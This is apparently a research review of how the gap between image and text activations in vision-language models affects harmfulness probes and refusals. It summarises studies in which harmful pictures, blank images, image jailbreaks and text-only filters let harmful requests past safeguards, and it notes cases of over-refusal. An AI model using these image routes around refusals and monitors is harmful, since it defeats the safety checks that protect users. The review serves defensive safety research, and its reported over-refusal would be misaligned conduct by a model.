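# The modality gap between image and text activations and its effect on harmfulness probes in vision-language models

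## How images enter a language model and what a harmfulness probe measures

A vision-language model is a language model that also accepts images. It converts an image into a series of vectors, places them alongside the vectors for the words of the prompt, and generates a written reply from both. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and safety researchers have built tools that look for signs of harm in the models' activations. An activation is the vector that a model holds for one token (a word, a piece of a word or a piece of an image) at one layer. The simplest of these tools is the harmfulness probe, a small classifier, usually linear, that scores activations as harmful or harmless.

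Researchers have mostly fitted these probes on text. But a picture and a sentence with the same meaning produce different activations, and the separation between them is called the modality gap. A probe that works on written requests may therefore misjudge an image with the same meaning. A series of experiments from 2024 to 2026 examined how often this happens and why.

Those experiments differ in three ways that are easy to confuse. The harmful content can be in the image, as when someone photographs a homemade weapon and asks how to improve "this", or in the text, with an innocent image alongside. The activation can come from the image's positions or from the very end of the prompt. The probe can also fail in two ways. All its scores may shift by the same amount, which makes the threshold wrong but preserves the ranking, or harmful and harmless inputs may no longer get different scores,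 which correcting the threshold does not fix.

### From the picture to the last token

LLaVA, an open model introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023), is a simple example of the basic design. Its vision encoder is a network that cuts a picture into patches and outputs a feature vector for each. The encoder comes from CLIP, an earlier OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions. A projector then maps the features into the space of word embeddings. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix $W$, with $H = WZ$, where $Z$ holds the encoder's features and $H$ the resulting image tokens, each with as many coordinates as a word embedding. The language model then processes image tokens exactly as it processes words. The overview *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes the image tokens as a prefix because they come before the written instruction.

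*Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) describes two stages of training. Engineers first freeze the encoder and the language model and train only the projector, on pictures with captions. Then they train the projector and the language model together on pictures with questions and answers. The first stage is meant to align image tokens with the language model's input space, but the training signal comes from the output text. The image tokens for a dog don't have to be close to the vector for the word "dog" as long as they lead to the right caption, so there is little reason to expect image and text activations to coincide.

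Newer models follow the same outline, but image features can enter the language model at several layers. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that compresses each 2 × 2 block of patch features into one image token, and a mechanism called DeepStack that also injects features from several layers of the vision encoder into several layers of the language model. *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language Models* (2026) covers nine released models with some form of this mechanism, in three independent implementations. The later injections in the original DeepStack carry extra, higher-resolution crops of the image, while those in Qwen3-VL carry the same grid of patches, taken from other layers of the encoder. In both designs, anyone measuring an image token's activation at an injection layer is measuring a mix of new output from the vision encoder and the results of earlier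 language model layers.

Inside the language model each token has a running vector that every layer updates. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, write the update at layer $l$ for the token at position $i$ as

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

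The attention term, which moves information between positions, runs only over positions 1 to $i$, so information from later tokens can't reach position $i$.

As a result, if the picture precedes the question, its tokens cannot contain any information about the question. The image-token activations for a photograph of a dog are identical at every layer whether the question that follows is "What breed is this?" or "How do I poison this?" A probe at those positions can in principle detect a harmful picture, but it cannot detect a harmful question about an innocent one.

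The other common place to measure activations is the last token of the input, where the reply begins. Every earlier position, including those of the image and the question, can influence the activation there. The last token is usually a formatting marker from the chat template, so it is the same whether or not the prompt includes an image. A comparison at the image tokens is between vectors for image patches and vectors for words, but at the last token both vectors belong to the same marker, so any difference between them must have come through attention. This difference is the image-induced shift, the change in the last-token activation when an image is added to a prompt or replaces text with the same meaning. The size of this shift need not correspond to the size of the gap at the image tokens. Later layers could extract the right information from image tokens that differ greatly from text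 tokens and leave almost no shift at the last token, or a modest gap at the image tokens could still produce a large shift.

### The older modality gap in CLIP

The term "modality gap" predates this work. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, introduced it for contrastive models such as CLIP, which have one encoder for pictures and another for text. Contrastive training raises the similarity between a picture and its own caption and lowers its similarity to the other captions in the batch. Both encoders output vectors of length one, so all embeddings lie on the surface of the same sphere, and one would expect matching pairs to end up close together. They do not. Liang and colleagues took 5,000 captioned photographs and computed

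$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i,$$

the average picture embedding minus the average caption embedding. Its length was 0.82, on a sphere where no two points are more than 2 apart.

Liang and colleagues attributed the gap to random initialization and the contrastive loss. A deep network with random weights maps its outputs into a narrow cone (in one untrained network, pairs of embeddings had an average cosine similarity of 0.99), and two encoders with different random weights produce different cones. The contrastive loss then keeps the cones apart. The loss rose when the researchers moved the image and text embeddings toward each other. When they started training with a gap of only 0.04, it grew to 0.75, compared with 1.30 after training from the usual initialization.

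Others have disputed nearly every part of this explanation. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, trained two image encoders on pairs of identical pictures, with no text and with outputs that overlapped at the start. After training, a linear classifier could still separate the two encoders' outputs perfectly, so they proposed the name "contrastive gap". This result counts against explanations based on a difference between pictures and words, but the distance between the two centers was only 0.06, compared with 0.66 for a fine-tuned CLIP in the same paper. The experiment shows that the loss can create a separation, but not where most of the distance comes from. Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, attribute the gap to an imbalance of information. A caption mentions only a fraction of what a photograph contains, and the image encoder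 cannot predict which fraction.

Theoretical work has not settled why the gap exists either. Yi, Douady and Chen (2025), in *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, proved that under idealized conditions the contrastive loss closes the gap, whether or not the embeddings form cones, unless each modality's embeddings collapse into their own lower-dimensional subspace. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, produced a gap from starting points with no such collapse. In their account, gradient descent first flattens each modality's cloud of embeddings along the line between the two clouds, then aligns the pairs in all other directions. This leaves a constant offset that the loss no longer acts on. As of July 2026, *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning* (2026) still reported that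 a mechanistic understanding was lacking.

In *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, Sharma and Saxena (2026) confirmed that the gap is mostly a constant offset. Across CLIP and its relative SigLIP, a single direction accounted for 94.4% to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image embedding and the average text embedding. But subtracting a fixed offset along that direction from the image embeddings lowered accuracy at zero-shot classification, the task of picking the best label for an image without task-specific training, from 60.71% to 58.65%. Schrodi and colleagues had also found that a simple shift closed the gap without improving performance. They attribute this to the fact that the classes closest to a given class among images are mostly different from the closest ones among texts, so shifting one set of embeddings onto the other does not align matching images and texts.

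Sharma and Saxena give the arithmetic for the classification case. The model scores an image $x$ against label $c$ by the product $x \cdot t_c$. Subtract an offset $\beta v$ from the image, and the score becomes

$$(x - \beta v)\cdot t_c = x \cdot t_c - \beta\,(v \cdot t_c).$$

The correction $\beta\,(v \cdot t_c)$ differs from label to label, so it raises some labels' scores relative to others for reasons unrelated to the picture. In the reported tests, the shift changed 27% of all predictions, making slightly more of them worse than better.

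Closing the gap can help or hurt, depending on the exact operation and the calculation that follows it. In the same experiments, subtracting the full average of each modality and rescaling, instead of subtracting an offset along one direction, raised accuracy by 2.47 points. Chowers and colleagues found that moving one modality toward the other's average made many models more robust to small perturbations without reducing accuracy.

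The CLIP gap is mainly of historical interest for vision-language models. LLaVA does not pass the words of a prompt through CLIP's text encoder, so the distance that Liang and colleagues measured does not exist inside its language model. But the effect of a gap still depends on the calculation that follows, and the effect on a probe is different.

### What a probe computes

A linear probe takes an activation $h$ and returns the score

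$$s = w \cdot h + b,$$

where $w$ is a vector of weights and $b$ a constant. Scores above a threshold count as harmful. To find $w$ and $b$, one collects activations for labeled harmful and harmless inputs at a chosen layer and position and fits an ordinary classifier, most often a logistic regression. As Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, points out, such a probe responds only to the component of $h$ along $w$. An activation can move any distance at right angles to $w$ and the score will not change.

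Suppose that a picture adds the same vector $\Delta$ to every activation. Each score becomes $w \cdot (h + \Delta) + b = s + w \cdot \Delta$. The probe has only one $w$, so every input's score moves by the same amount. In CLIP's classification, each label has its own vector, so the same shift can change the labels' scores by different amounts. A constant shift of any size or direction cannot change how a linear probe ranks one image against another, so a worse ranking must have another cause.

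There is a simpler way to get a direction than fitting a classifier. Average the activations of the harmful inputs, average those of the harmless ones, and subtract:

$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h(x).$$

The vector $r$ is a difference-in-means direction. Projecting a new activation onto $r$ gives a score, so $r$ can be used in place of $w$. Unlike logistic regression, taking the difference in means doesn't account for how the activations spread around their averages, so the two methods can give noticeably different directions.

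Arditi and colleagues used this recipe to find what they called the refusal direction. In each of 13 chat models they computed $r$ from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, at every layer and at each of the template tokens after the instruction, and kept the candidate with the strongest effect on refusals. Erasing that direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Although the name refers to refusal, they sorted the instructions by whether they were harmful. Sorting by refusal would give nearly the same groups for plain written requests, since chat models refuse almost all the harmful ones and almost none of the harmless ones. The groups would differ where a model answers harmful inputs. Strictly, "refusal direction" means the difference in means between inputs the model refuses and inputs it accepts.

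### Harmfulness and refusal are separate readings

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue that a language model represents whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. According to the LessWrong post of the same name, they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers. At the end of the instruction, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the prompt, they clustered by whether the model would refuse or comply, so harmful requests that the model would answer clustered with harmless ones.

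Clusters alone would be weak evidence because harm and refusal so often occur together. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a test in which the harmfulness and refusal directions should lead to opposite answers. They followed each instruction with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to reply "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless instruction, the correct reply is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This suggests that the two directions encode different things.

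The harmfulness and refusal directions are separate but not independent. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the angle between them at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and least similar in the late layers, 20 to 28. Whether an experimenter finds one property or two therefore depends partly on the layer chosen. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that softer wording of the same harmful request lowers the harmfulness and refusal readings together.

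A harmfulness score read at the end of the instruction may depend a good deal on which token is there. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) tested this and found that the token at that position explained the scores in 71 of 75 training runs, and the paper stopped using the harmfulness direction as a point of comparison. Reading the score at the fixed template marker at the end of the prompt avoids this problem, but evidence from Zhao and colleagues suggests that refusal dominates there.

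With images, a harmfulness probe therefore need not predict refusal, or vice versa. An image could weaken the refusal reading without changing the harmfulness reading, and a probe fitted to one would not show what happened to the other.

### How good text probes are on text

A text probe that performs poorly on images may already have performed poorly on text. Tsatsos fitted probes to four base models, which have had no chat training. The prompts came from XSTest, in which safe and unsafe requests share the same alarming words ("How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?"). Probes are usually scored by AUROC, the probability that a random harmful input scores above a random harmless one, with 0.5 as chance. On kinds of XSTest prompt withheld from training, the probes reached 0.88 to 0.93, while the best classifier using only the prompt's text reached 0.73, so the probes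 had clearly picked up something beyond vocabulary.

On prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench, the probes' AUROC fell to between 0.67 and 0.84, and the text-only classifier scored 0.64. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sound harmful, and 0% to 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos also set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, but it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, which received lower scores. All of these prompts were English text, so a study that reports a drop on images needs to show that the drop is larger than a change of dataset alone would cause.

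Karne's results also support this. On softly worded harmful requests, the AUROC of activation probes stayed high, but the share of requests they detected at a fixed threshold fell sharply.

### Offset and lost separation: a worked example

Suppose a hypothetical probe gives harmless text requests an average score of −2 and harmful ones an average of +2, with a threshold of 0. Scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so the separation $d$, the difference between the averages in standard deviations, is 4. Tsatsos derives that AUROC equals $\Phi(d/\sqrt{2})$ for normal distributions of equal width, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The probe's AUROC on text is therefore about 0.998. Images can make the probe less accurate in two ways.

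| Input | Harmless average | Harmful average | AUROC | Harmful inputs flagged | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | −2 | +2 | 0.998 | 98% | 2% |
| Images, offset of −3 | −5 | −1 | 0.998 | 16% | almost none |
| Images, separation of 0.8 | −0.4 | +0.4 | 0.71 | 66% | 34% |

With the offset, every image scores 3 points lower than the equivalent text. The probe still ranks images as well as it ranks text, so AUROC stays at 0.998, but only 16% of harmful images score above the threshold, which would make the probe close to useless in deployment. Moving the threshold to −3 is enough for it to again catch 98% of harmful images with 2% false alarms. Re-centering makes the same correction without labeled harmful images, by subtracting the average activation of neutral images before scoring.

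When the separation shrinks to 0.8, the fixed threshold catches 66% of harmful images, more than before, but it also flags a third of the harmless ones. Moving the threshold doesn't fix this. A threshold strict enough to bring false alarms back to 2% would catch about 12% of harmful images, and one loose enough to catch 98% would flag 88% of harmless ones. Because $w$ no longer separates the two classes well, a new probe is needed, and it can work only if the activations still distinguish harmful from harmless images along some other direction.

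The share of harmful images caught at a fixed threshold does not distinguish these cases on its own, and would even rank them in the wrong order. AUROC does distinguish them, but only if the harmful and harmless inputs are in the same modality. Suppose someone tests the offset probe on harmful images, which average −1, and harmless text, which averages −2. The separation between those groups is 1 and AUROC is 0.76, which looks like lost separation even though the probe ranks images well. If the test instead compares harmful text with harmless images, the same offset raises AUROC to almost exactly 1.

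A probe's AUROC also depends on the harmless examples. Balani and Panda (2026) showed this with languages instead of images in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*. They fitted a probe on English prompts and applied it to translations. Earlier work had found near-perfect AUROC in languages with little training data and had concluded that the probe only needed a new threshold, which is the offset diagnosis. Balani and Panda got the same result when they used plainly innocuous prompts as the harmless class, with an AUROC of 0.977 in Amharic for the model Qwen2.5-7B. When they used the look-alike prompts of XSTest instead, AUROC dropped to 0.561 in Amharic, barely above chance, but stayed at 0.997 in English. Poorer translations may account for some of the drop in Amharic, but AUROC also fell by 0.208 in Telugu, compared with 0.039 in Arabic, although the translations into those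 two languages were about equally good. An AUROC near 1 on images therefore supports the offset diagnosis only as far as the harmless images resemble the harmful ones.

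## The same harm shown as a picture and written as a caption

Xu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Mechanism Transfer in Large Vision-Language Models*, tested whether vision-language models treat pictures and text alike by giving them the same harmful scenes in both forms. They used 20,531 images of pornography, blood, insulting gestures, alcohol, cigarettes, guns or knives, and paired each with a machine-generated caption. They gave a model either the picture or the caption, asked it to describe the toxic content, and counted a refusal as a successful defense.

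LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL-Chat, open models that are now several generations old, refused captions far more often than pictures. For guns, Qwen-VL-Chat defended against 86.90% of the captions and 5.72% of the pictures.

In *Zero-Shot Defense Against Toxic Images via Inherent Multimodal Alignment in LVLMs*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) repeated the image half with largely the same pictures, asking models to describe them. The rates were even lower, including in two newer models, LLaVA-NeXT-8B and Janus-Pro.

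| Model | Pornography | Insulting gestures | Alcohol | Guns | Knives | Written harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.2% | 1.6% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 57.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-8B | 4.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 95.6% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 97.3% |
| Janus-Pro | 6.7% | 1.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% | 0.4% | 100% |

The last column uses 520 requests from the AdvBench benchmark. It is a looser comparison than the one with Xu and colleagues' captions, because a written request for help with a crime differs from a photograph of a knife in more than modality.

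Models don't always defend well against written requests either. LLaVA-1.5 defended against only 57.7% of them, and Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *How Does Vision-Language Adaptation Impact the Safety of Vision Language Models?* that adding vision to a language model often weakens the safety it already had. Xu and colleagues' explanation, that models still refuse harmful text but fail to extend those refusals to pictures, probably fits some models better than others.

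### Locating the refusal layers

To explain the difference, Xu and colleagues first looked for the layers at which harmful text begins to push a model toward refusing. Normally a model multiplies its last-token activation by an "unembedding" matrix $W_U$ only after the final layer, to get a score for every possible next word. One can apply the same matrix earlier, at any layer $l$:

$$p^{(l)} = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\, h^{(l)}\big).$$

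This gives a rough estimate of what the model would write if it stopped at that layer. Xu and colleagues compared each layer's estimate with the previous layer's. They took the layer where "sorry" and similar words gained probability fastest as the point where the refusal begins.

Counting refusal words is a standard shortcut. Arditi and colleagues also used the probability of such words as a quick substitute for generating whole replies, but they read it at the model's output, where $W_U$ is meant to be applied. Readings from earlier layers are less reliable. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) showed that they systematically favor some words over others until the very end of the network. If this bias changes with depth, it would not cancel out when one layer is compared with the next, and could make "sorry" appear to jump at a layer where nothing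 about refusal has changed. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) found that the top-ranked words in the earliest layers were mostly rare ones, probably because the vocabulary contains so many of them.

Another problem with Xu and colleagues' method is that they added a prompt telling the model to apologize. This prompt also makes "sorry" more likely, so the layers they found may be where the model starts following the added instruction, and the refusals it learned in training could start in other layers.

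Readings of this kind are also only correlational, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes. Xu and colleagues found some causal support by masking the harmful input at particular layers and checking whether the model still refused. They concluded that the activations at the refusal layers were crucial. This shows that a refusal needs information available at those layers, but later layers could still determine whether the model refuses.

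In *HiddenDetect*, Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025) later applied a similar reading to image jailbreaks, which are prompts that use a picture to try to get around a model's refusals. They collected refusal words from models' responses to harmful image-and-text prompts, then measured how closely the last-token reading at each layer matched those words. The refusal signal was weaker and peaked later for jailbreaks with generated images than for direct requests. But direct harmful requests kept a strong signal even when paired with a matching generated picture. The jailbreaks also used indirect wording, so the delay can't be attributed to the pictures alone.

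### How similar the picture and its caption are inside the model

Xu and colleagues then compared pictures with captions layer by layer. At each layer they averaged the activations of all the image tokens into one vector, $\bar I^{(l)}$, and those of the caption's tokens into another, $\bar C^{(l)}$, and computed the cosine similarity of the two. They found too little similarity at the refusal layers. In their explanation, the picture reaches those layers with its meaning shifted relative to the caption, and a mechanism trained on text fails to recognize it. (Later work on when image tokens come to resemble text in general used finer measures than this.)

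Averaging over every image token dilutes the signal from a small object. LLaVA-1.5 turns a picture into 576 tokens, so a gun that covers 20 of them contributes about 3% of the average, and the rest comes from the background. A ten-word caption of the same photograph might include two words about the gun. The two averages would differ even if the model represented the gun identically in both.

The comparison also lacks harmless pictures. If harmless photographs are just as far from their captions, a low similarity is weak evidence about harm. An offset between image and text activations could lower the similarity, but so could a loss of separation between harmful and harmless inputs, and the similarity alone can't distinguish them. The similarity is also measured at the image tokens, while the model starts its reply from the last token.

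*Risk Awareness Injection* (2026) connects the similarity measure more closely to behavior. It compares image tokens with directions built from unsafe keywords instead of with captions. In Qwen2-VL, the similarity differed between jailbreaks that succeeded and those that failed, and the paper concludes that the projector puts harmful image tokens too far from the model's representation of unsafe words. This difference is better evidence than a low average similarity, but it is still a correlation, and some test images had harmful text printed on them.

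### Adding the caption's activation to the image

The most interesting experiment in Xu and colleagues' paper is an intervention. They took the caption's average activation at a given layer and added it to the image tokens there:

$$h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)} + \bar C^{(l)} \quad \text{for every image token } i.$$

Refusals of harmful pictures increased, most of all when the addition was at the refusal layers. Xu and colleagues read this as evidence that the gap between image and text activations causes the failure, since making the image tokens more like text restores refusals.

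The caption of a gun photograph mentions a gun, and its average activation $\bar C^{(l)}$ carries that information. This average equals $\mu^{(l)} + c^{(l)}$, where $\mu^{(l)}$ is the average activation of text in general and $c^{(l)}$ is the part specific to this caption. Only $\mu^{(l)}$ relates to modality. If $c^{(l)}$ caused the refusal, then the experiment gave the model a description of the gun, and the model refused as it would have if the description had been written in the prompt.

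Two controls could distinguish these explanations. The first would add only $\mu^{(l)}$, computed from harmless captions, which would move the image tokens toward text without adding information about a gun. The second would add the gun caption's activation to the image tokens of a garden photograph. If the model then refused to describe the garden, the content of the caption would be responsible.

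Adding the caption's average $\bar C$ to an image token $h$ raises their cosine similarity, but it may not close the gap, because it can increase the distance between them. The distance is $\lVert h - \bar C\rVert$ before the addition and $\lVert (h + \bar C) - \bar C\rVert = \lVert h\rVert$ afterwards. If the two vectors have equal length and a cosine similarity above 0.5, the token ends up farther from the caption's average than it started. The experiment does support the location of the refusal layers, because the same kind of addition had more effect there than elsewhere.

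Gou, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Closed, Safety On*, had tried the extreme version of this intervention some months earlier by replacing the picture with words. Their method, ECSO, asks the model whether its first answer is harmful. If so, the model writes a caption of the picture and answers again from the caption alone. They tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on pictures that consisted of a harmful phrase in printed letters. For phrases about illegal activity, the share of harmless answers rose from 22.7% to 96.9%, slightly above the 94.9% for plain text questions. Part of that improvement comes from the second prompt, which also tells the model to answer in a harmless and ethical way, and not from the change in modality. Gou and colleagues give this as the reason ECSO could beat plain text.

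### Training image tokens to resemble captions

If dissimilar activations are the cause, training them to be similar should help. Xu and colleagues' remedy, Text-Guided vision-language Alignment (TGA), adds a loss for this to the ordinary training on output text. It compares the image with its caption inside the language model, at all $N$ layers. Its central term is

$$-\sum_{l=1}^{N} \cos\big(\bar I^{(l)}, \bar C^{(l)}\big),$$

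which falls as the image's average activation turns toward the caption's. A further term involves a related text retrieved for each image, and encourages the image to be closer to its caption than the retrieved text is. Training includes no examples of refusing harmful pictures, so any new refusals of pictures should be the text refusals carrying over.

The trained model's defence rate on harmful pictures ranged from 9% for blood to 31% for guns. That is a real improvement on rates near zero, but well short of the 86.90% that Qwen-VL-Chat reached on captions of guns. Either TGA closes only part of the modality gap, or the gap is not the only reason that models defend less well against pictures.

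Zhao, Li and colleagues' comparison makes the result harder to interpret. TGA averaged 21.2% across the seven kinds. They also fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 in three other ways, using a harm detector or ECSO to find harmful training images and replace the target answers with safe ones. Those models averaged 17.6% to 23.1%, although their training included nothing to bring image activations closer to text activations. The size of TGA's gain therefore isn't evidence that the gap was the cause. Better evidence for the gap is that TGA reached a similar average without training on safe answers.

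ECSO did much better when applied while the model was answering, averaging 52.8% for LLaVA-1.5, but it also wrongly flagged 10.7% of neutral images. Unfortunately, Zhao, Li and colleagues list no false-positive rate for TGA, and a model that refuses more pictures of every sort would also score higher. The appendix to Xu and colleagues' paper includes a refusal to describe a man drinking beer.

### What the pairs have in common

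The beer drinker example illustrates a problem with the whole benchmark. Three of its seven categories of "harmful" picture are alcohol, cigarettes and knives, and most people would want a model to describe a photograph of a kitchen knife. Low rates in those categories may be reasonable behavior. The figures for pornography and blood are better evidence of a failure, though a content moderator or a blind user could have good reason to want those pictures described too.

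The captions are a second weakness. Xu and colleagues' design depends on each caption having the same meaning as its picture, but captioning models differ widely in how much of the harm they describe. In *ToViLaG*, the source of the bloody and pornographic pictures, Wang, Yi and colleagues (2023) had several models write ten captions for each of 21,559 toxic images and scored the captions with an automatic toxicity detector. The share of images that got at least one toxic caption ranged from 0.74% with one model to 40.41% with another. The detector measures offensive language, so it could score a calm description of a bloody scene as harmless, but the range still means that different models can turn the same picture into very different text.

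It is hard to say which way this biases the comparison. A bland caption that omits the gun makes the text easier to answer, so the measured difference between text and pictures is too small. A caption like "a man pointing a gun" has the opposite effect, because it states outright the one harmful thing that the model would have to find in a busy photograph.

The instruction also matters, because a model asked to describe "toxic" content can infer that something is toxic, whatever the picture shows. In *VLSBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024) found this sort of leak in four widely used safety benchmarks. A judge model that saw only the text flagged almost every harmful pair that it flagged with the picture included, with a difference of under one percentage point in each benchmark. Xu and colleagues used the same task for captions and pictures, so the leak can't explain the difference in refusal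 rates between the two, but it could have raised both rates. It may be one reason that Qwen-VL-Chat refused 5.72% of gun pictures in their test and only 0.5% in Zhao, Li and colleagues' test, although the later study also used a different judge, GPT-4o.

Finally, the design has no condition that pairs a caption with an irrelevant picture, so it can't separate the effect of a harmful picture from the effect of any picture. Simply adding a picture can have a large effect. In *The Uncontrolled Variable* (2026), attaching a blank image raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's refusal rate on harmless but alarming-sounding prompts from 12% to 63%.

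*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses several of these weaknesses by crossing eight image conditions with three types of question. It tested ten models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B. In one condition the image showed a harmful scene, and in another it showed the harmful request in writing. In both, a neutral question asked for steps to carry out the activity in the image. All ten models refused the written requests more often than the scenes. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89.2% of the written requests and 57.8% of the scenes.

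Both kinds of picture enter the language model as image tokens, so the image format can't be the whole reason a model fails to refuse. Li and colleagues think the models read the words in the picture, which triggers refusals learned from text. The comparison is imperfect because a written request states an intention that a scene only suggests. Still, it indicates that refusal may depend on how explicitly an image conveys the harm, which Xu and colleagues' comparison did not separate from modality.

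The same study supports Xu and colleagues' assumption that refusals of pictures depend on mechanisms learned from text. Li and colleagues identified 48 to 130 neurons in each model that drove refusals of harmful text. Holding those neurons at their average values for safe text lowered refusals of pictures of harmful scenes by an average of about 20 percentage points, even though the question beside each picture was neutral.

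### Image-editing systems in 2026

The imbalance between text and pictures also appears in commercial products. Yang, Wu and colleagues (*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, 2026) tested systems that edit an uploaded picture according to a written instruction. They paired each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe images with nine instructions. Some instructions were neutral, such as to improve the image quality, some asked the system to hide sensitive content, and some asked it to add harmful content or make it more prominent.

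Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image blocked 87.1% of the harmful instructions, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini blocked 81.6%. When the instruction was neutral and the picture was unsafe, they blocked 24.2% and 22.4%. Those figures overstate how much the systems responded to unsafe pictures, because they also blocked 10.6% and 6.8% of neutral instructions for safe pictures. When the instruction was harmful, each system's block rates for safe and unsafe pictures were within half a percentage point of each other.

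Alibaba's Qwen system did not follow this pattern. It blocked 7.2% of harmful instructions and 12.0% of neutral edits to unsafe pictures through its commercial interface, and the publicly downloadable version blocked nothing.

The harmful instruction and the unsafe picture differ in content, so this comparison doesn't repeat the caption experiment. Someone who asks for a violent photograph to be made more persuasive wants new harm, but someone who asks for it to be brightened may be a journalist, and Yang and colleagues concede that whether to refuse the second request is debatable. Sexual images were the exception. Across all instructions, GPT allowed 60.4% of edits to safe pictures in that category and 14.8% of edits to unsafe ones. Yang and colleagues suggest that this is due to mature classifiers for sexual images. If so, the systems can respond to a picture when someone has built a detector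 for it.

That explanation also makes it risky to infer anything about activations from these results. A commercial system may put filters around the model. A filter that reads only the instruction would produce much the same pattern, however well the model represented the picture. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), the text-only filter Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of 100 harmful prompts when they were written as text and none when the same content was in an image. A filter that also read images blocked 99 in both cases.

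## What a blank image does to the model's activations and refusals

A blank image provides the control that Xu and colleagues' comparison lacked. If adding a blank image to a written request changes the model's reply, the image's content can't be the reason.

In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) used this control on LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and ShareGPT4V, a model of the same type. Their main dataset, VLSafe, has 1,110 malicious written requests, each with a benign picture that the model doesn't need in order to answer, so all the harm is in the text. They gave the models each request in five forms: with its original picture, with a blank image, with the original picture under random noise, with a caption instead of a picture, and on its own. The table gives the share of replies that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct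 judged unsafe.

| Model | Original image | Blank image | Noisy image | Caption | Request alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 61.53% | 56.87% | 57.21% | 5.52% | 1.91% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 31.80% | 38.51% | 32.88% | 1.25% | 0.68% |
| ShareGPT4V | 57.09% | 52.36% | 55.29% | 5.32% | 4.13% |

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, adding a blank image to the request raised the unsafe rate by 55 points. Using the original picture instead added less than 5 more. A caption describing the picture, with no image, raised the rate by less than 4 points. Nearly all of the effect came from the presence of an image. In the 13B model, the blank image raised the unsafe rate more than the original picture did.

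Without an image, 1.91% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's replies were unsafe, compared with 56.87% with a blank one. Training on images can erode a language model's refusals, but that can't explain this difference, because the trained weights were the same in both cases. The model could still refuse these requests, but it mostly stopped doing so when image tokens came before them.

The effect was smaller on a second dataset of 330 jailbreak prompts collected online, which Liu and colleagues paired with ordinary photographs. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe replies to 12.73% of the prompts alone and 23.94% with a blank image. Adding a caption also changed the rate, lowering it to 4.85% on this dataset but raising it on VLSafe.

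Other tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B also found that harmful requests succeed more often with a blank image, but the increases were smaller than the 55 points on VLSafe. In *VLM-GUARD* (2025), which shares an author with Liu and colleagues' paper, a blank image raised the success rate of 100 malicious requests from 15% to 34%. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an increase of 28 points on another set of harmful prompts.

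### Activations with and without an image

To look for a cause inside the models, Liu and colleagues plotted the last-token activation at the top layer for every version of every input. They reduced the activations to two dimensions with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Inputs with an image, even a blank or noisy one, were separate from inputs without an image. The separation appeared in all three models and was clearest on VLSafe. Liu and colleagues conclude that an image moves the activation out of the region where the language model learned to refuse.

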